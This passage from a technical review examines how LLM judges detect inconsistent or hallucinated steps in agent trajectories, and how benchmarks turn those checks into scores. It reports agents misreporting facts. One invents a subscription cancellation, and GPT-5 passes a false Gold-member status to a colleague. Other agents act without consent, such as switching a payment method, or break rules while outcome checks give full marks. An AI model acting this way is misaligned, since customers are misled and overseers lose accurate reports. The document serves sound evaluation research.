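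The best judge found the exact step in 26.8% of the failed coding runs and 32.3% of the failed computer-use runs, both of which average about 30 steps. In the biology runs, which average ten steps, the best judge found the exact step in 63.2%. The table gives the coding results for four judges. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall and the number of runs.

| Judge | Exact first mistake | Within three steps | Failed runs flagged | Correct runs flagged |
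|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 70.6% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 82.0% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 62.1% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 31.7% | 17% |

Claude's location score is low partly because it found no fault in two thirds of the failed runs, so it could not identify the right step in those runs.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is far easier than locating it, citing best detection F1 scores of 69.9% for coding and 88.2% for computer use. But a judge that flagged every run would score about 68% and 86%, because about half of the coding runs and three quarters of the computer-use runs had failed. GPT-5.5 came close to flagging every run on computer use, where it flagged about 80% of the correct ones. The best judge clearly beat the flag-everything baseline only in biology, where most runs were correct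 (80.0% against about 54%).

Results are similar on Who&When, a third set of natural failures, in which people marked the step with the decisive mistake. *CatchBench* (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on naming that step in 126 runs. Eight models scored between 33% and 45%.

### Why TRACE's figure is so much higher

Kim and colleagues report a score of roughly 95% for TRACE, far higher than these results. Much of the gap arises because the tests count different things.

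TRACE scores each step separately, and most steps are consistent. Suppose a judge catches 80% of inconsistent steps and wrongly flags 5% of consistent ones. If 5% of all steps are inconsistent, it labels 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80, or about 94%, of steps correctly. To find a root step at position 15, the same judge has to pass the fourteen consistent steps before it and then flag the fifteenth. If its errors are independent, the chance is 0.95¹⁴ × 0.80, or about 39%, compared with 65% for a root step at position 5. A judge can therefore label most steps correctly and still often fail to find the root step, especially in longer trajectories.

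Planted errors also differ from natural ones. Each planted error in TRACE's test set contradicts a tool output, which natural errors need not do. Mohammadi's 14-billion-parameter judge flagged 44 of 50 planted cases in which the agent stopped too early. When a real agent ran the same support desk, it produced 13 faulty episodes, all of them early stops, and the judge flagged 6. Seven of the real agent's replies read as if the case were resolved, which the planted ones never did. Thirteen episodes is a small sample, but the lower detection rate is what one would expect.

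TRACE's team kept only trajectories that its checking models accepted. For AgentHallu, Liu and colleagues had four models judge every trajectory and removed those on which all four agreed, to keep the hard cases. AgentHallu is therefore good for comparing judges but poor for estimating how often they err on ordinary trajectories.

HaluCheck sits between the two, with planted errors but root-turn scoring, and so do its results.

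### When most steps are fine

The probability that a flag is correct depends on both the judge and how common inconsistent steps are. For example, suppose the same judge checks 1,000 steps, of which 50 are inconsistent.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent steps | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Consistent steps | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| All steps | 87.5 | 912.5 | 1,000 |

If 50 of 1,000 steps are inconsistent, a judge that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the consistent steps would produce, on average, 40 correct flags and 47.5 false alarms. Only 46% of its flags would be correct. Catching every inconsistent step would raise this to just 51%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 81%. When errors are rare, a judge's false-alarm rate therefore matters more than the share of errors it catches. Longer trajectories are more likely to contain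 a false alarm. At a 5% rate, a flawless 20-step trajectory has a 64% chance of receiving at least one if false alarms are independent.

The 5% error rate is realistic for steps that follow a correct one. In the TRAVERSE data, such steps were wrong 3.0% of the time in coding and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the next was wrong 40% and 58% of the time. At an error rate of 40%, about 91% of the judge's flags would be right. Flags late in a trajectory that has already gone wrong are therefore fairly trustworthy, but the first flag is the least reliable, even though it matters most to a developer.

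False alarms also distort the average. The true share of consistent steps in the example is 0.95, but the judge would report 0.91. An evaluator who knows the catch rate r and the false-alarm rate a can estimate the true share of inconsistent steps, p, from the observed share of flags, f:

p = (f − a) / (r − a)

Here, (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) recovers the original 0.05. The correction fixes the average but doesn't identify which flags are wrong, and it works only if r and a hold for the agent being checked. If an agent's style makes the judge more likely to flag its steps, the false-alarm rate will be higher for that agent.

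Estimating a small false-alarm rate takes many clean trajectories. Mohammadi's best judge flagged none of 100 clean trajectories, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of trajectories were faulty, between 55% and 100% of its flags could be correct.

### What the judge reads and what its instructions ask

The same model can reach different verdicts on the same trajectory, depending on how much of the record it is shown and what it is told to look for. Mohammadi separated these two effects by planting four kinds of fault that leave the agent's final reply unchanged, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. The judge's score is the share of faulty trajectories it flags minus the share of their clean originals it flags, so a judge that flags both at the same rate scores 0, even if it flags every faulty trajectory.

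| | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the request and reply | 0 | About 0 |
| Reads every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The judge had to read the agent's steps to detect any of these faults, and finding all of them also required the right instruction. In an earlier run, a judge that read only the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty trajectories, depending on the kind of fault. Those flags were false alarms rather than partial success, because the judge's input was identical for the faulty and clean versions.

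Even when the judge saw every step and was given the stricter instruction, it hardly checked the agent's reply. In 50 trajectories, the agent added one of four sentences containing an invented promise or claim to an otherwise correct reply. The judge caught one of these sentences all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 trajectories. In one trajectory, the reply included "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no tool output mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps and reported no fault. An evaluator who wants the reply compared with the record should probably use a separate check for that.

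Giving a judge more context does not always help. Scores on TRAIL fell as records grew longer, and some judges did better with TRACE's evidence bank than with the whole dialogue. It is more useful to add material that could contradict the step, such as the tool outputs missing from PIPA's prompt.

The software that runs the model also affects how many clean trajectories are flagged. When Mohammadi repeated the reply-only prompt a few months later on a newer version of the same software, the number fell from 33 to 23 out of 100.

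### One step at a time or the whole trajectory

AgentHallu offers a test of PIPA's argument that a judge can score several steps together without harm. In one condition, the judge read the whole trajectory at once. In the other, it read the first step, then the first two, and so on, and stopped when it found a hallucination.

| Judge | Detection F1: whole | Detection F1: step by step | Root step found: whole | Root step found: step by step |
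|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.2% | 68.5% | 32.7% | 42.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.1% | 51.1% | 19.0% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.8% | 52.2% | 21.2% | 31.2% |

Grouping made little difference to detection, as one would expect from PIPA's argument, but it made the judges much worse at locating the inconsistent step. GPT-5's 42.7% is higher than the 41.1% Gemini reached from a single reading, but it took nearly three times as many input tokens on average.

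Part of the gain may come from hiding later steps from the judge. Judges that read the whole trajectory often picked the step where an error became visible instead of the step where it began. In one trajectory, the agent guessed in its first plan that a paper's publisher was Elsevier, and the guess shaped its later searches. Qwen3-32B picked step 4, where the agent stated the conclusion. A judge that had read only step 1 could not have picked step 4. The experiment also changed the wording of the question, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

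### Strict and lenient judges

Judges given the same task can have very different thresholds for flagging a failure, as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did on the coding runs. The wording of the prompt can also change the threshold, but few experiments isolate its effect. For example, CAST's instruction to treat doubtful arguments as hallucinated was never compared with a milder version. In Kruthof's study of research proposals, the stricter judge found many more failures.

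Mohammadi measured the effect of a stricter flagging rule by running the step judge three times on each trajectory. Flagging a trajectory when any run flagged it, rather than when most did, raised the share of invented promises and claims caught from 16% to 36%, but doubled false alarms from one to two per 100 clean trajectories. If 5% of trajectories were faulty, the share of flags that were correct would fall from 82% to 70%.

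Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens after a flag. If a person reviews it, a lenient threshold wastes some of their time. If the flag blocks a refund, a false alarm can keep a customer from getting a valid one. Either way, the evaluator should first run the judge on clean trajectories and publish the false-alarm rate with the scores.

### Judges from the agent's own model family

Several studies have found that judges favour agents built on models from their own developer. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges rated agents that handled customer complaints. After adjusting for how generously each judge scored overall, the study found that every judge favoured its own model family most, though this preference was weakest in GPT-5.

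*GAUGE* (2026) measures same-family bias in simulated customer conversations. As a judge, Claude Opus 4.8 gave higher scores than GPT-5.5, and on a seven-point scale the gap was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents than for others. That figure could reflect two biases, because GPT-5.5 may also have inflated the scores of agents from its own family. The two judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. Same-family bias therefore matters more when agents are held to a fixed pass mark or have close scores than when they are ranked and their scores are far apart.

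A judge might also prefer its own family's work because that work is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises earlier studies for mixing the two explanations. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes one remedy from earlier work, which is to use tasks with verifiable answers to separate a deserved preference from a harmful one. Planting errors in agent steps would serve the same purpose.

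These studies concern overall ratings, which depend more on taste than a yes-or-no question such as whether a date matches. Liu and colleagues looked for this bias in their scoring of explanations and found none. GPT-5's scores for its own explanations differed from human scores by 0.15 points out of 5, about the same as its scores for other models' explanations. It is still safest to use judges from at least two model families and report their scores separately.

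### Search, voting and training

Letting a judge reason for longer helps a little. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B found the root step in 23.5% of AgentHallu's faulty trajectories, up from 21.2%, and its detection F1 rose from 51.8% to 58.6%. On TRAIL, OpenAI's o3 was slightly worse at naming error types when its reasoning effort was lower. Qiu and colleagues also report gains from reasoning, but for factual texts rather than agent trajectories.

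Mohammadi's majority vote over three runs cost three times as much as a single run and was no more accurate. Of the 42 invented promises and claims the vote missed, 32 were not flagged by any of the three runs, so no other voting rule could have caught them.

Judges find the inconsistent step more often when they use the dependencies between steps to decide where to look. *FALAT* (2026), which uses this approach, found the exact step in up to 46.0% of automatically generated trajectories and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones, compared with 38.8% and 18.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, the best model without the method. *DeFA* (2026), which also uses dependencies, reached 52.7% accuracy on Who&When with about nine model calls per trajectory, while the next-best method reached 43.5% with seven. On runs of 33 steps or more, DeFA's accuracy was only 17.2%.

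Training a judge has given mixed results, which may depend on the kind of errors used for training. Qiu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on planted errors. Both improved on HaluCheck's own test set but did worse on agent trajectories from AgentHallu. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter judge, on natural errors that people had labelled. They report that Scout locates the first mistake better than much larger models do, even in biology runs, which its training data did not include.

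The reward for Scout addresses the same problem as the base-rate example by multiplying the share of good steps passed, R_c, by the share of bad steps flagged, R_i. On a failed trajectory, a judge that passes everything or flags everything therefore gets zero for its step verdicts. Averaging the two shares would give 0.5 to a judge that never flags anything.

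## How benchmarks and training use consistency scores

A low consistency score can lower an agent's quality rating by a few hundredths or remove all credit for a task, depending on how the evaluator uses the score. PIPA reports the score next to the success rate. Other benchmarks rate every reply, or don't count a success if the agent broke a rule or misinformed the customer along the way. Teams that train agents use similar checks to decide which trajectories a model should learn from.

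### A score reported next to success

*ToolTurns* (November 2026) has 2,620 problems, each with three requests. The first request leaves out details that a tool needs, and the simulated user reveals them only when the agent asks. In one problem, the user asks when the upcoming "big game" is but doesn't at first mention the Lakers, the NBA or October. Two follow-up requests then build on the agent's answers.

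A judge model, gpt-oss, scores each finished dialogue on five aspects. To score consistency, it lists the facts the agent took from tool outputs and checks whether later statements change or contradict them.

| Consistency score | What the judge found |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | No inconsistencies |
| 0.75 | A minor one with no material effect |
| 0.5 | A noticeable one that makes the agent less reliable |
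| 0.25 | One or more major contradictions |
| 0.0 | Repeated or severe contradictions |

The overall quality score is a weighted average of correctness (0.30), consistency (0.20), relevance (0.20), efficiency (0.20) and adaptability (0.10). Dropping one level on consistency therefore lowers the overall score by 0.05. It can't turn a success into a failure, because the judge decides separately whether the agent resolved each request.

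This rubric is much narrower than PIPA's. An agent that misreads a fare and then repeats the wrong figure loses no consistency points, because the prompt counts misreadings under correctness. An agent that never reuses a fact from a tool automatically scores 1.0. Read literally, the rubric penalizes an agent for correcting its own misreading, since the right figure contradicts the earlier wrong one.

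| Agent | Consistency | Overall quality | Requests resolved | All three resolved | API calls per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.924 | 0.817 | 56.3% | 26.0% | 3.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.899 | 0.759 | 67.5% | 36.4% | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.898 | 0.809 | 69.6% | 39.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.873 | 0.693 | 55.2% | 24.9% | 10.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.866 | 0.740 | 64.5% | 33.9% | 8.3 |
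| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.858 | 0.709 | 61.0% | 29.0% | 10.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.839 | 0.646 | 57.0% | 25.1% | 15.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.837 | 0.683 | 60.9% | 29.3% | 14.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.836 | 0.685 | 67.9% | 37.7% | 17.4 |

The nine agents have similar consistency scores, ranging from 0.836 to 0.924. After weighting, this gap changes the overall score by less than 0.02, while the gap in efficiency changes it by about 0.05. Full-dialogue success varies much more, from 24.9% to 39.8%.

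Across the nine agents, the overall quality score has a rank correlation of only 0.23 with the share of requests resolved. The correlation for consistency alone, calculated from the figures in the table, is about −0.1. With so few agents, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, and GPT-5.4-mini has a large influence on both. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.64 for overall quality and about 0.2 for consistency.

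Consistency is more closely related to the number of API calls an agent makes, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. The agents that called tools least tended to have the highest scores, perhaps because they collected fewer facts that they could contradict.

### How GPT-5.4-mini scored high and resolved little

GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest calls of any agent and handled 28% of opening requests without calling an API. It formally gave up in 6.9% of its final answers, compared with 0.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. In 63 dialogues, it scored at least 0.9 on overall quality but resolved none of the three requests.

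In one of these dialogues, a user asks about the Samsung Galaxy S23. The phone database returns a list of brands that stops at Lenovo, so the agent can't find Samsung's ID. GPT-5.4-mini fetches the same list twice, explains that it is incomplete and gives up. It scores 1.0 for consistency and 0.925 overall, but has no successes.

Claude Opus 4.8 tries some brand IDs that are not on the list, gets unusable data, tells the user the database is unreliable, and describes the phone from its own knowledge. It also scores 1.0 for consistency, but 0.60 overall, with three successes. TRACE, which counts remembered facts as hallucinations, would probably give a lower score to the answer that satisfied the user. The results don't settle which agent behaved better, but they show why a perfect consistency score is weak evidence that an agent helped.

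The judge may account for some of the weak correlation. It agreed moderately with human raters on the quality aspects (a weighted kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and better on success (0.68). The judge model is also one of the nine agents.

The success judge can also make errors because its input includes only the part of the dialogue that belongs to the current request. In one dialogue, a tool returns a wallet balance of 2.50 ETH and 3,000 USDC, two digital currencies. The user then asks for a breakdown, a different tool returns an empty list, and the agent repeats the earlier balances. The judge labels them fabricated because its input doesn't include the first tool's output. The agent did not invent the numbers, but it made a mistake by not pointing out that the two tools disagreed.

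All nine agents did better on the opening request than on either follow-up. This blind spot may account for some of the decline, but nobody has measured how much. In a keyword search of the judge's reasons, complaints of unsupported content appeared for 7.3% of failed opening requests and 16.5% of failed follow-ups.

### Rating every reply

Acikgoz, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TD-Eval*, have a judge rate each of the agent's replies from 1 to 5 on three dimensions:

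- **Conversation cohesion:** does the reply fit the user's message and the dialogue so far?
- **Backend knowledge consistency:** does it match what the database returned?
- **Policy compliance:** does it follow the rules for that service, such as not booking before the user has given the key details?

The judge reads the database results, which PIPA's prompt doesn't include, but it doesn't rate the agent's thoughts or tool calls, so an invented value lowers the rating only if it affects a reply.

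This check found errors that older success measures missed. In a dialogue from MultiWOZ, a standard collection of tasks such as booking restaurants and trains, a database search returned no match, but the agent recommended a restaurant anyway. Later turns corrected the error, so the dialogue got full marks on both usual measures. In a τ-bench conversation, the agent told a customer the shop had 12 t-shirt options when it had 10. The benchmark's text match accepted the answer, which can happen when the right number appears elsewhere in a reply.

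Nine people rated 90 dialogues with 490 turns to test the judge. The table reports agreement as Gwet's AC1, which works better than kappa when most ratings are alike.

| Measure compared with human ratings | Agreement |
|---|---|
| TD-Eval, by turn | 0.56 |
| LMUnit, another LLM judge, by turn | 0.43 |
| TD-Eval, whole dialogue, MultiWOZ | 0.63 |
| MultiWOZ's usual success measure | 0.40 |
| TD-Eval, whole dialogue, τ-bench | 0.47 |
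| τ-bench's own success rule | 0.43 |

In an earlier round, ten people who rated the same five conversations agreed with one another at 0.56, so the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree among themselves. But its advantage over τ-bench's own rule is small. Nearly 90% of the ratings in that earlier round were a 4 or a 5, which suggests that the study had few bad turns to test the judge on.

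A single serious error lowers an agent's average rating only slightly. If a five-turn dialogue receives fifteen ratings, fourteen of them 5s and one a 1, the average is 4.73, which is still higher than the average of any of the nine models tested (3.69 to 4.49). A developer looking for errors should therefore read the lowest ratings rather than the mean.

Acikgoz and colleagues also have a judge choose the better of two whole dialogues, partly because close averages are hard to interpret. They rank the models from these choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first. Mistral-Large is second in the paper's text but fourth in its table.

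### Making consistency a condition of success

Cao and colleagues' method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, gives an agent no credit for a task if it fails any of six checks. The method starts with the benchmark's own result for whether the agent succeeded. A judge then compares what the agent observed, said and did. The examples below come from τ-bench airline runs that earned full marks.

| Check | What the judge compares | An error in a run with full marks |
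|---|---|---|
| Data faithfulness | Tool outputs and replies | The agent says that a flight at 23:00 leaves at 5 p.m. |
| Policy faithfulness | Company rules and replies | The agent promises free cancellation for 48 hours, which no rule allows |
| Policy compliance | Company rules and actions | The agent cancels a booking for a reason that the rules don't accept |
| Execution consistency | Replies and actions | The customer agrees to a transfer to a human, but the agent never makes the call |

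The other two checks are whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered every direct question. Each check gives 1 or 0 for the whole run, and the final score is the product of all seven verdicts:

U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf

U is the benchmark's verdict. The next four terms are policy compliance, policy faithfulness, execution consistency and data faithfulness, and the last two cover the customer's wishes and questions. Because the terms are multiplied, an agent that passes five checks and fails one scores zero.

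| Agent | Shop: success | Shop: after the checks | Shop: successes lost | Airline: success | Airline: after the checks | Airline: successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The checks disqualified between 27% and 78% of successes. On the shop tasks, Mistral ranked ahead of Kimi before the checks and behind it afterwards. The airline ranking did not change, and GPT-5 stayed first in both domains. The effect on repeated runs was larger. GPT-5's pass^4 on the shop tasks fell from 0.58 to 0.24, and no other pass^4 score was higher after the checks.

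One disqualified run contains an especially clear contradiction. A customer claims to be a Gold member and demands compensation for a delay. GPT-5 looks up her profile, which lists her as a regular member. But when it transfers her to a human colleague, it describes her as a Gold member in the summary it passes to the transfer tool. The run earned full marks because the agent had looked up the customer and left the database unchanged. The colleague could easily have paid her compensation she was not due.

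In another run, a customer changing to a cheaper flight chose a certificate as the payment method. The tool rejected it, and Kimi switched to a gift card without asking the customer again. The final database matched the answer key, which listed the gift card, so the benchmark counted the run as a success.

A strict rule like this needs an accurate judge. If each of the six checks wrongly failed 2% of clean runs and the errors were independent, about 11% of clean successes would lose their credit. Cao and colleagues read all 131 disqualified airline runs and confirmed 94–95% of each agent's disqualifications. Restoring the others would change the results only slightly. For example, Mistral would lose about 75% of its airline successes instead of 78%. The review covered only flagged runs, so it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed.

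The rule also ignores severity, so failing to mention an exception to a baggage rule counts as much as cancelling the wrong booking. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk. They also note that the method can't find flawed reasoning behind correct behaviour, because it compares only what the agent observed, said and did.

### Filtering training data

Consistency checks can also determine what an agent learns from. CAST used its judges' labels to train a critic, then trained agents on successful runs that the critic had helped to produce. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns ordinary web text, such as instructions for claiming hospital expenses, into invented conversations between a user and an agent with tools. It then uses a judge to discard bad examples before training.

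After a program has checked the format of each call, Qwen3-32B judges the whole conversation on three yes-or-no questions:

- Does any tool call use a value that the conversation neither provides nor reasonably implies?
- Does the agent wrongly claim that it can or can't do something?
- Does the agent misstate the context, for example by changing a date, number or ID between turns without new evidence?

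A conversation fails a question if even one turn is bad, and the system keeps only conversations that pass all three questions. The exception for new evidence allows legitimate updates that a simple test for changed values would reject.

The table compares Qwen3 models that the team trained on 10,000 synthetic conversations against versions trained without the filter. The first row is the multi-turn part of BFCL, and the others are from τ²-Bench.

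| Test | 8B, no filter | 8B, filter | 32B, no filter | 32B, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, multi-turn | 27.4% | 30.3% | 44.3% | 44.9% |
| Shop, average of four runs | 42.8% | 44.5% | 56.8% | 55.5% |
| Shop, solved at least once in four | 71.1% | 75.4% | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Airline, average of four runs | 22.0% | 22.0% | 35.0% | 35.5% |
| Airline, solved at least once in four | 36.0% | 40.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

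The filter helped the smaller model more. Of BFCL's 800 multi-turn conversations, the 8B model passed 23 more with the filter, while the 32B model passed only five more, a gain that could easily be chance. On the shop tasks, the 32B model's average was slightly lower with the filter. Rewriting the conversations to make them harder had a much larger effect, raising the 32B model's BFCL score from 32.5% to 44.9%.

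BFCL is also an imperfect test of this filter. Liu and Han found that the official scorer skips the turn on which the agent should ask for a missing value, so a model that had learned not to invent values might get no credit for it on that turn. On the 200 conversations that lack a required value, filtering raised the 8B model's score from 24% to 28% but lowered the 32B model's from 40% to 38.5%.

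A more accurate judge might produce larger gains. Qwen3-32B did little better than random guessing at detecting faulty trajectories in AgentHallu, although that test is harder because the faults often come from outside the conversation. A strict filter can also remove many of the long, difficult examples that are most useful for training, because each additional call is another chance for a false alarm. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of valid calls, independently, it would discard about 15% of flawless conversations with 16 tool calls, which is roughly the average in the synthetic data, but only 4% of those with four.

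### What a check on the final state misses

Outcome checks score only the agent's final result. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) compares final databases, as τ-bench does. This comparison accepts any sequence of steps that leads to the correct database, but it gives only a yes or no, so it doesn't show where a failed run went wrong.

A faulty run can also end in the correct final state. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) checked τ²-Bench conversations against rules that a language model had extracted from the agent's instructions. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with full marks, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule.

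That figure reflects how well the agents followed procedure more than how consistent they were with the record. Of the 723 violations found, 449 were cases of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. In one run, the agent cancelled the right duplicate bookings but lost points for remarking that the new itinerary made more sense, because the rules forbid subjective comments. All three agents tested averaged at least 98 out of 100 on a separate check for invented arguments.

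Newer models show a similar gap in a business setting. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (Vo, Doshi and Sheinin, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on two tasks that divide a company's revenue among its software applications. Of the 164 runs that passed all seven checks on the final state, 151 (92%) failed at least one check on the steps.

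Much of the 92% reflects the number of checks, which was 104 for one task and 80 for the other. An agent that passed each of 104 independent checks 99% of the time would pass all of them in only about 35% of runs. However, not all the failures were trivial. In 106 of the 162 runs that had the right final figures but failed some other check, at least one root problem was inconsistent data. For example, agents often saved monitoring data with the wrong values.

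Outcome checks can also penalize good work. In one airline run studied by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 correctly refuses to cancel or change a ticket and offers the customer a new booking instead. The customer accepts, but the simulator ends the conversation in the same message, so the agent can't make the booking. The run gets full marks because the database is unchanged. If the agent had made the booking, it would have scored zero.

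### What step checks miss and cost

Step checks can't replace outcome checks because they miss many failures. Sharma and colleagues used their score for the agent's replies to predict which runs would fail the benchmark's own test. The score had an AUROC of 0.68 (0.5 is chance), and at one threshold they examined, it flagged only 48% of the failures. They explain that some database errors don't show in the conversation. An agent can follow every rule and contradict nothing, but still leave the database wrong because it never learned a fact it needed.

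Sharma and colleagues' checks used about nine model calls and 78,000 tokens per run and took 139 seconds. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, they cost about $19 per thousand runs. Comparing two databases costs almost nothing, but someone has to write the correct end state for each task. Sharma and colleagues didn't need these answers because their rules came from the agent's existing instructions.

Deciding what the flags mean takes more work. Vo and colleagues stress that a flagged run is not necessarily defective. In 71 of 240 runs, the agent used a tool that was not on their approved list, but some of these tools were harmless utilities. Another check required the agent to record zero memory use when it could not divide a server's memory among applications. The agent's instructions did not include that rule, so the check had revealed a gap in the instructions rather than a clear mistake by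 the agent.

One mistake can also cause several checks to fail. Runs in that study failed 6.3 checks on average, which the team traced to 2.7 root failures by recording which checks depend on others. Sharma and colleagues also warn that an agent that invents a required value may lose points three times for that one error, by failing the argument check, departing from the expected plan and missing the expected result.

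Step checks can also penalize agents for completing a task in a different but valid way. *DynSTEER* (2026) criticizes evaluators that compare a trajectory with a single reference path for this reason. PIPA and TRACE avoid that problem by comparing steps with the record instead of an ideal solution, although PIPA still marked down correct trajectories that used a different order.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, so *GroundEval* (2026) leaves private reasoning out of its checks. It uses fixed rules to check what the agent looked up, what it had access to and when. This avoids relying on a judge or on faithful reasoning, but it finds misread tool results later.

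### When an agent corrects itself

The two approaches' scores differ most when an agent makes a mistake and then fixes it. Suppose the agent in the flight change writes "21 May" and searches for that date, then notices the error, searches again for 20 May and completes the change correctly. An outcome check gives the agent full marks, but state consistency counts the faulty thought and call against it. The extra thought and call bring the total to eleven states, so the score is 9/11, or 0.82.

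The table compares this with two mistakes that the agent doesn't correct. In one, it books the right flight but tells the traveller that the $120 certificate was worth $210. In the other, it books a flight for 21 May.

| Use of the check | Wrong search, then corrected | Right booking, wrong certificate value in a reply | Flight booked for 21 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final database | No penalty | No penalty | Fails |
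| State consistency | Small penalty | No penalty if only the reply is wrong | Penalty for each state the judge marks |
| Rating of each reply | No penalty if no reply has the wrong date | One low rating | Low ratings for the affected replies |
| Condition on success | May lose all credit, if the judge counts the search as misreading the request | Loses all credit | Has already failed |
| Training filter | Discards the conversation | Discards the conversation | Discards the conversation |

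There is a good case for not penalising the corrected search, because it changed nothing and the traveller never heard about 21 May. Developers also want agents to notice their mistakes, and penalising visible corrections could train agents to stick to their first answer. Similarly, a filter that discards every conversation with a slip leaves the model with no examples of an agent catching its own mistake. Xu and colleagues' system does ask for examples of error recovery, but an example can pass the filter only if the agent has not invented a value or changed one without evidence.

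One reason to count the slip is that the agent may not notice it next time. A success rate from a small set of tasks can hide a habit of misreading dates if the agent happened to catch every error in the test. Some mistakes also do damage before the agent corrects them. In TD-Eval's restaurant example, the user spent at least a turn believing a match existed. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, the agent can't undo a change to the database, so noticing the error afterwards doesn't help.

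Some newer benchmarks distinguish between making a mistake and recovering from it. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) has a neutral label for steps that explore without making progress, so an agent doesn't lose points for a search that turns out to be unnecessary. Fabricating evidence and repeating a failed action without a real change of approach still count as errors.

*RITE* (2026) tests what agents do when a shopping tool silently returns a wrong value. It judges separately whether the agent later obtained evidence that corrects the value and whether the final answer is correct. An agent can obtain that evidence and still answer wrongly, so a single score would not show which part failed.

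For an agent that serves customers, it makes sense to judge a corrected mistake by what the agent did before correcting it. If the agent had only thought or searched, the evaluator can record the mistake for the developer and still count the task as a success. If the agent had already told the customer something false or charged a card, the correction came too late to prevent the harm, and the mistake should count against the agent even if the final database is right.
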